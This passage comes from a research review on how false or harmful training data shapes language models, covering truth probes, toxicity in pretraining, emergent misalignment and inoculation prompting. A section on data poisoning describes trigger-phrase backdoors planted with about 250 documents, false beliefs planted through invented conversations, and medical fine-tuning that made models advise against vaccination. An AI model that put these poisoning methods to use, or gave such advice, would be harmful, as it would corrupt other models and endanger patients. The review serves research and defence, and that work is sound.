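|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO (control) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The controls rule out a general improvement in answering questions. But the gain from true answers may partly reflect TruthfulQA's bias toward "no", which the researchers acknowledge, and the 5-point gain on the other questions could be due to chance. The drop of more than 23 points after training on false answers is harder to dismiss. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for untruthfulness spreading to new questions than for truthfulness doing so.

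Research on harmful behavior also supports the idea of personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on incorrect answers in a narrow field activates features of a "misaligned persona". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to pretraining documents on themes such as villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Models can apparently learn about a kind of speaker from documents without adopting its behavior, though these documents were about harmful characters rather than factual errors.

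The equation experiment made the task easy by giving every source its own token. In ordinary text, a model has to infer the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models hardly favor reliable news sites even when a prompt names them.

Fact-checking sites label only a small share of false statements, but Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model might use those labels to identify untruthful sources and then distrust the sources' unlabeled claims too. They did not test this. The model would have to connect a label with other text from the same source, which the disclaimer experiments did not require.

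### Why random errors are easier to reject

A model can separate true statements from false ones without favoring the true ones. If half of the training data follows one set of rules and half follows another, something besides this ability would have to make the model favor the correct set.

Krestnikov (2026) studied this in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, using worked mathematics problems that included factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Half of the solutions were correct and half were wrong, with no labels or named sources. In some datasets, each wrong solution had a random plausible error. In others, every wrong solution of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained the main models, which had 3.5 to 86 million parameters, from scratch.

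The first version of the paper reported that models strongly preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors, but not to ones that followed a consistent false rule. It attributed this difference to compression, because a model can store a consistent rule compactly, whether true or false, but has to memorize random errors one by one.

A later version reported a flaw in the measurement, which compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer at a time. Suppose the correct answer appears half the time, and five errors share the other half equally. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%. The correct answer is then five times as likely as any single error, although the model has no preference for truth.

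The revised measure adds up the probabilities of all possible wrong answers. A correct share above 50% then means the model favors the correct answer more than its frequency would suggest. The table gives results for the standard dataset, with the original measure for comparison.

| Parameters | Random errors, correct answer beats one error | Random errors, correct share | Consistent false rule, correct share |
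|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 79.5% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 86.2% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 87.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 88.3% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The preference for correct answers over random errors is real but much smaller than it first appeared. In a harder dataset, where every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, only the largest of these models had this preference. No model in the table preferred correct answers to ones that followed the consistent false rule. The smallest model favored the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it accounted for 80%.

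Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models reject false systems more strongly as they become more complex. The effect seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In one experiment with a 474-million-parameter model, each error was chosen from a set of possible wrong answers to the problem. The correct answers' share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when one visible digit determined it. Results were similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters. A share below 50% could mean that the model had shifted toward the false answers or only that it was less sure of the correct one.

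### When many wrong sources produce a right answer

The flawed measure is still useful, because a chatbot usually has to give one answer. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The experts made different errors, so no single wrong answer was as common as the right one.

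The model's accuracy depended on how it selected answers, and stayed close to the experts' 20% when it sampled them in proportion to their probabilities. *Transcendence* (2024) described the same effect in models trained on chess games, where choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote and removes individual players' mistakes.

Following the majority doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, and the falsehoods in TruthfulQA are of this kind. A model can still learn the right answer if people write more about subjects they know well, because accurate sources then supply more of the text on each subject. This may not hold for health myths, since people who believe in a home remedy can write about it more often than doctors do.

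### What each study assumes about errors

| Study | How the data make truth distinguishable | Form of the errors | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | False statements appear together | Random attributes | With no false examples, the separation doesn't appear |
| Joshi and colleagues | The same sources are truthful on many subjects | One false meaning per operator | Models don't reliably extend a source's truthfulness to new cases |
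| Krestnikov | Correct answers follow rules, while errors are hard to predict | Random errors or a consistent false rule | Models show no preference for truth over a consistent false rule |
| Abreu and colleagues | Errors differ between experts | Random substitutions | Shared misconceptions survive the vote |

The false meanings in Joshi and colleagues' data were as consistent as Krestnikov's false rules, but their models could still distinguish true answers from false ones because the data named the source of each equation. Consistent falsehoods can therefore be easy to separate from the truth and still be hard to reject. A model might easily identify a conspiracy theory with its own vocabulary and websites as a group of claims, but that wouldn't be enough for it to learn that the claims are false.

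Text that checks claims against each other might help a model favor true claims over consistent false ones. Krestnikov added verification steps to the problems with a consistent false rule, and the share of comparisons in which the smallest model favored the correct answer rose from 47% to 71%. In the 86-million-parameter model, it rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. These figures use the older measure, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds, a fact-check that shows how a claim conflicts with other facts could teach a model more than a label does.

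### Toxic text in pretraining

The closest large experiment on adding bad text to pretraining concerns toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, with two models trained at each proportion.

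Models trained with more toxic text were better at judging whether a passage was toxic. Linear probes also detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the one trained with none. Their average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but they reached high accuracy in more parts of the network. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores between 31% and 33% whatever the share of toxic text.

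The researchers think rare concepts get poor representations because a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions in its activation vectors. They measured how much a concept i overlaps with others as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a concept's direction. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, the overlap of a rare concept fell as the model saw more examples of it. With less overlap, developers should be able to suppress a concept without disturbing others.

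They then compared several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. The table gives toxicity on one of two tests, from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No toxic text in pretraining | 10% toxic text in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
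| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Toxic training data made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment the model trained on it was less toxic than the model trained without it. Strong steering made the model trained on toxic data worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised its loss only to 2.65 and still gave it a lower toxicity score than the clean model had under strong steering, which raised the clean model's loss to 2.88.

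Adding more toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a dose of 10% and rose at higher doses, but stayed below the clean model's. With DPO, the score on this test was 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that label each training text with its toxicity and later prompt the model for non-toxic text. On one toxicity test, the better of the two scored 19.0, compared with 29.1 for a prompted model whose training data included 10% unlabeled toxic text. But on the other test, the labeled model scored 30.1 and the unlabeled model 24.8. Neither approach was clearly better with prompting alone, and the unlabeled model's advantage came from steering.

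### From toxicity to falsehood

These results support keeping some bad text when developers plan to correct the model later. Applying them to falsehoods is harder, and the researchers leave other kinds of unwanted text to future work.

Posts from 4chan form an unusually clear cluster. Like the toxic Reddit posts in Wang and colleagues' experiments, they can be recognized by their vocabulary and tone, but these features help little in recognizing a falsehood.

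Suppressing a falsehood also requires a true answer to replace it, whereas a model that avoids an insulting tone can still answer most questions. Joshi and colleagues' small model could choose the true answer because it had learned both the true and the false one. On an obscure subject, a model would have no true answer to choose if its training data contained only the false claim.

The 10% figure doesn't carry over either, because it depends on the size of the model, the amount of training and the text. Krestnikov's results suggest that the form of the errors matters too. If many documents repeat one false claim, that claim could become the model's most likely answer, whereas the same number of documents with unrelated mistakes might leave the correct answer most likely.

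In the example at the start of this section, filtering out all the unreliable documents would cut the share of false statements from 16% to 5%. But the remaining falsehoods would be spread evenly, so one false statement would no longer make the next more likely. The model would have fewer falsehoods to imitate, but training would also do less to teach it to recognize them.

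## When false training data does harm

Researchers often use data poisoning to find out how much harm unlabeled false text does. They add false or malicious text to a model's training data, as an attacker would, and measure what changes.

### How much false text it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models take more documents to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

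With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

This result is about a triggered behavior and may not carry over to false beliefs. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more ordinary text does little to stop the model from learning what follows the trigger. But a larger dataset usually contains more true statements that contradict a false claim about a well-known subject, so planting the claim could take more documents.

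Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*) tried to plant false beliefs in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In one version of the attack, the poisoned documents were invented conversations that gave wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California, and favored one product over another in 50 more. The team then fine-tuned the models as chatbots and applied DPO. The models still leaned toward the planted answers when the questions were worded differently and the prompt contained no trigger.

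If the attacker's text was split equally among the 100 comparisons, each received about a million tokens. Slocum and colleagues used one to five million tokens to plant each claim, while the 250 gibberish documents totaled 420,000 tokens. These experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, and Zhang and colleagues didn't look for the smallest amount of text that plants a false belief.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Dose | Outcome | Type |
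|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Triggered behavior |
| Zhang and colleagues | 600 million to 7 billion | 0.001% of pretraining data | Gibberish after a trigger | Triggered behavior |
| Zhang and colleagues | 600 million to 7 billion | 0.1% of pretraining data | Wrong answers to comparisons | False belief |
| Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim | Use of the claim in other tasks | False belief |

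The documents don't all have to be different. Slocum and colleagues planted the more plausible claims about as well by repeating a much smaller collection many times. Obscure subjects may be especially easy targets. Ferentinos and colleagues describe "data voids", subjects on which so little information exists that a hostile group can easily become the most authoritative source.

When false text makes up a much larger share of the training data, it can overwrite what a model already knows. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models with 50% to 100% false content. More than 55% of the models' answers changed from true to false. Commonsense reasoning also got worse, but scores on alignment tests barely changed.

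### Wrong answers in medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can do harm more directly, because it teaches a model how to answer users. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models write harmful responses to notes on real hospital patients, such as advice against vaccination or a prescription for a dangerous combination of drugs. They then fine-tuned some models on the harmful responses and others on normal ones. The table shows how often two of the models gave each recommendation.

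| Model | Recommendation | Before training | Normal responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vaccination | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Vaccination | 99.5% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dangerous drug combination | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

The effect grew with the share of harmful examples in the data. For CT scans and X-rays, which the researchers trained the models to order unnecessarily, it leveled off at about 75%. The models' advice changed, though not necessarily because of a false belief. The researchers counted recommendations and didn't ask the models whether vaccines are safe.

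Standard tests would not have detected most of this harm. On three medical exams, GPT-4o scored an average of 1.4 points lower after training on harmful responses than after training on normal ones. The researchers describe the scores as similar, although one of the nine scores was 6.5 points lower.

### A false story can outlast its details

Poisoning experiments usually plant one simple claim, but real misinformation often combines several. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, but only 24 of them had been charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

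Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed with other text. They trained control models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked all the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models trained on the false posts said people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for the models trained on corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the false number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an audit that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of these answers.

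The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" asserted such arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Models trained on passages that gave 183 but described the people as charged never claimed there were arrests. Correcting only the number would therefore have left in place the more important falsehood, the claim of arrests.

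### Correcting the model afterward

Further training on other text doesn't always undo the harm done by false training data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their triggers, which made a model switch from English to German. But when Tian and Rizoiu continued training their models on text that didn't mention the false capitals they had planted, the models gave the false answers in 146 of 165 cases, up from 121.

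Training on the true capitals worked better on direct questions, where the models favored the right answer at least 96% of the time. But in the card game that used the same facts, they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the eight cards. Models that had the same corrective training but no earlier false training scored 88.4% in the game.

The corrected models rarely picked the false capital either. They answered the game's yes-or-no questions almost at random, which looks more like a damaged skill than a remaining belief. In three runs with one model, this happened when false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training. When both had appeared together, the models still scored 82.7% after correction. This gives some support to including the truth alongside a falsehood from the start instead of adding it later.

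### True facts can also cause errors

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when every example is true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

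The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they eventually did learn them, they made more mistakes about things they had known before. A simple formula predicted their test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half of a dataset is unknown to the model. After learning only the known half, the model should score about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown half too, its score should fall to about 36.4%.

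The harm was worst after long training on unknown facts alone. Accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% after a few passes through the data to 55.8% after 50 passes. When the researchers stopped training as soon as accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the models had learned few of them.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later research. One study reported that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar facts in its training data. Another found that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

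Correction pairs could cause the same problem if the fact-checks contain many details that are new to the model. Developers could reduce the risk by writing corrections from facts the model can already reproduce, or by stopping training early.

### Bad advice can change conduct elsewhere

Joshi and colleagues found that training a model on false answers to some questions made it less truthful about others. The harm can also extend beyond truthfulness. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad behavior in one narrow field, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

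*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a test with GPT-4o in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, the researchers had GPT-4o write about 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any one field produced broad misalignment, and the degree was similar across fields. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which included advice never to see a doctor.

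A smaller open model, OLMo 3 7B, behaved similarly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). It gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. The rate of misaligned answers varied widely between questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm.

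Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across repeated training runs. It appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. With medical data, stopping early prevented a more general loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases. Unknown facts also did most of their harm late in training, so stopping early seems a sensible precaution against both problems.

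Mixing in ordinary conversations may also reduce the harm. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, mixed equally with ordinary chats. Only one became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. The paper attributes this to the added chats, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that some of the models might not have become misaligned even without them.

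In all of these experiments, the assistant gives the bad advice as its own. In correction pairs, the assistant rejects the falsehood, so training on them shouldn't teach the model to act as a bad adviser. The risk is greater if someone mistakenly puts false answers in the assistant's responses.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting can limit the spread of misalignment by including an instruction in the training examples that asks for the bad behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to data that would otherwise cause emergent misalignment, and misalignment fell substantially in all three settings they tried. The prompt may work for the same reasons as the instruction to pretend in Slocum and colleagues' chats.

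The technique left the narrow behavior in place. The researchers suggest that their prompt countered general malice but not the specific habit in the data. Similarly, a model trained on false answers could behave well in general but still repeat those falsehoods.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests a related method, which marks unsafe text with an invented word. After fine-tuning on risky advice, 21% of answers to similar questions were misaligned, compared with 49% without the method. On other subjects, 17% were misaligned, compared with 41%. Inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

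However, a model that shows little misalignment in an ordinary test can still show it under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it under various other system prompts. Several harmless prompts that looked nothing like the training prompt brought back substantial misalignment. These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The researchers also found that mixing in harmless data, as in the experiment with ordinary chats, can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

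*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they produce internal activations closer to those produced by the training prompt. Two prompts can produce similar activations even if they look unrelated to a person, so developers can't easily list the prompts to avoid.

### When the label is wrong

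So far, the researchers always knew which text was false. A developer who labels a large corpus will get some labels wrong, and the mistakes may mostly affect true statements. Suppose that 16% of statements are false, as in the previous section's example, and that an automatic checker judges 90% of true statements and 90% of false ones correctly. Out of 1,000 statements:

| | Marked false | Not marked |
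|---|---|---|
| 160 false statements | 144 | 16 |
| 840 true statements | 84 | 756 |

The checker marks 228 statements as false, and 84 of them, or 37%, are true. If the developer only filters out the marked statements, the training data loses some true text, but if they are turned into correction pairs, more than a third of the pairs train the model to deny something true. Fact-checkers' collections of debunked claims should contain far fewer such errors, but these collections cover far less text.

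The damage also depends on how the training uses the label. Putting a disclaimer above a true article might do little, since models mostly internalized plausible claims despite disclaimers. Marking a falsehood as reliable can matter more, because models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment absorbed occasional falsehoods that carried a usually reliable tag.

In preference training, a wrong label rewards the false answer. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels on otherwise similar pairs is wrong at random. The average DPO loss is then lowest when

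σ(βm) = 1 − ε

If 10% of the labels are wrong, training should still move the model toward true answers, but only until βm reaches ln 9, or about 2.2. If half are wrong, training teaches no preference between true and false answers. Errors clustered in one subject do more harm, because most labels there could be wrong even if the overall error rate is low. In one model that Chaduvula and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO, correcting wrong labels more than halved the hallucination rate.

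Krestnikov's results also suggest that random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones, where a labeler misjudges every claim of a certain kind in the same way.

### Who decides what is false

Some labels are hard to assign even with all the facts available. The bushfire posts gave 183 as the number of arson arrests, when it was actually the number of people facing legal action. Labeling a whole post false could teach a model to reject the number, while labeling it true because the number appears in a police statement would endorse the false claim about arrests. Labeling each claim separately would avoid both errors, but it takes more work and judgment.

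People may also disagree about whether a political claim is false. Ferentinos and colleagues argue that developers need to decide how to handle such cases before they use any technical tool, and that they should intervene in political topics only with caution. They suggest giving authoritative sources more weight on sensitive subjects, though someone still has to choose those sources. Raza and colleagues' rule of using only thoroughly discredited claims keeps most contested claims out of the training data, but the model then gets no training in how to handle them.

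## What probes show about how models represent truth

Most of the experiments so far evaluated models by their answers, which can be misleading. A model may reject a claim only because it has learned to contradict users, or repeat a planted claim even though its weights still store the correct fact. If a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, developers could use linear probes to check whether a model trained on a false claim still represents it as false.

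### How to build a truth probe

A researcher collects simple, undisputed statements, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false ("The city of Paris is in Japan"), and labels each one. The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records the activation vector in one layer, usually at the last word or the closing period, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. The model's weights don't change.

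The researcher then uses the labels to fit a direction w in the space of activations. For a new statement with the activation vector h, the probe's estimate is

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the training vectors, and σ is the function used in the DPO loss to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers often find w by logistic regression, which adjusts w until the estimates fit the labels. A simpler method sets w to the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

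Real vectors have thousands of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), but this example uses two. If the true statements average (1, 2) and the false ones (−1, −2), then μ is (0, 0) and the simpler method gives w = (2, 4). A true statement at (1, 2) scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and a false one at (−1, −2) scores −10. The function σ turns these scores into probabilities very close to 1 and 0.

A probe that works on new statements about cities may still have learned something specific to cities. The standard test is therefore to apply the probe, unchanged, to statements about other subjects. The toxicity probes in Wang and colleagues' work on SLUNG are based on the same idea, with toxic and harmless text in place of false and true statements.

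### Early results

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained classifiers on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The classifiers were small neural networks rather than linear probes, but they too took only the activations as input. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the procedure on a larger Llama model and added statements about capitals. The classifiers were right 69% to 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

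Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already shown, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, that a probe could do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers. The probe gives the version ending in "Yes" a probability p₊ of being true and the version ending in "No" a probability p₋. Training minimizes

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

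The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is small when at least one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5, which favor neither answer, give 0.25. The formula does not use information about which answer is correct. The researchers expected few properties other than truth to meet both conditions.

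Averaged over five models, these probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model still contained information about the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

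In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used very simple statements to study Llama 2 models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes transferred less well in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Moving the activations

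A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's answers. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activations directly. The model read two labeled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, then had to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones.

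In the table, a score of 0 means the change had no effect on the model's answers. A score of 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
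| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the second had around twice the effect. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses the direction a probe has found.

The direction in the bottom row came from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It still changed the answers considerably, which is a reason for caution about the method. The effect may arise because true statements about Spanish words are also much more likely as text than false ones. The experiment also changed only whether the model judged a given statement true, so it concerns how the model recognizes true statements more than what it asserts.

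### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann negated the science statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers that had been right 81% to 83% of the time on the originals were right only 37% to 41% of the time on the negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53% to 60%.

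Contrast-consistent search did no better in the same study. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned only which sentence contained a negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same general weakness, that the method can pick up another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

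The two-dimensional example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. In it, the first number represents truth and the second represents how closely the model associates the city with the country. The table compares a probe trained on the first two statements with one trained on all four.

| Statement | Activation | Score, w = (2, 4) | Score, w = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
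| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A probe trained only on plain statements relies mostly on how strongly the things mentioned in a statement are associated with each other. Strong association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. When the training data includes both kinds, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on truth. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved how well probes carried over to other topics.

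*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the success of probes depends more on the language model than on the probes themselves. More recent work suggests that the choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But they ranked negated statements almost exactly backward between layers 4 and 10, as the first probe in the table does, and ranked them well only in the middle layers. The model seems to represent how a sentence is worded first and whether it is true only in later layers.

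That can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their language model. But their model was older, and their classifier was a small neural network, which may pick up quirks of its training statements more easily than a linear probe.

Poulis and colleagues also found a limit with statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. For these, and for arithmetic with several operations, true and false statements separated only in later layers, and probes trained on one task worked much less reliably on another. Many real-world falsehoods also take more than one step to check, for example when a genuine figure appears with the wrong description.

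### True, likely or widely believed

A probe might also be measuring how likely a sentence is as text. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated sentences, where likely text can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, their largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the truth probes must have been measuring something more than likelihood.

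It is harder to rule out that a probe detects common belief rather than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence. For such statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "true or asserted in textbooks", so a probe for any of these properties would pass the usual tests. Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple statements.

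This ambiguity matters for labeled falsehoods because misconceptions are commonly believed but false. If a probe classifies "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as true, the model may have internalized the myth, or the probe may be detecting that people often say it. The model may not even represent these two things separately, since Ravfogel and colleagues argue that it comes to represent as true whatever most of its training data supports. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

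In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish what is true from what sounds true, using the models' answers rather than probes. Their prompts contained labeled examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

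The researchers ran this test on many copies of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. The models switched repeatedly between judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true, even while their training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable.

A single further training step hardly changed the answers, so momentary instability doesn't explain the switches. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which one the model uses. Larger models generally did better across the tests, but they switched in the same way on harder tasks.

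A model could score low on this test and still represent truth. The examples in the prompt fit two rules, "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", and the model may be able to follow either. Probing the same copies would help show whether the representation of truth is missing or just unused.

The switching is also a reason to be cautious about fine-tuning experiments. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different copies of a model on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly less so. The effect of training on labeled falsehoods could likewise depend on which copy a researcher starts from.

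### Information the model does not use

Levinstein and Herrmann describe a person whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The person can forecast accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. A probe could likewise extract accurate verdicts from activations that the model uses for something else. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore follow the philosopher Harding and accept a pattern of activations as a representation of truth only if it contains information about truth, the model uses it to perform its task, and it can sometimes be wrong.

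*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a clear case of a model containing information that its answers don't use. The researchers measured how well probes and answers separated true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0 means no separation and negative values mean that false statements ranked above true ones. For negated statements about geography, a probe on the base version of OLMo 2 7B separated the two perfectly and scored 4.54, while the model's answers scored 0.80. The answers of another base model, Apertus, scored −0.88.

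Supervised fine-tuning raised the score of OLMo's answers to 3.36. The probe's score was perfect before and after, which suggests that the training changed how the model used information it already had. But on statements about a wider range of facts, where the base model's answers (1.79) already scored close to the probe (2.15), fine-tuning made almost no difference. Training on correction pairs may similarly help most where a model represents the truth but doesn't use it when answering.

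*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the truth directions of base models and their fine-tuned versions were very similar, and that a probe trained on one worked almost as well on the other.

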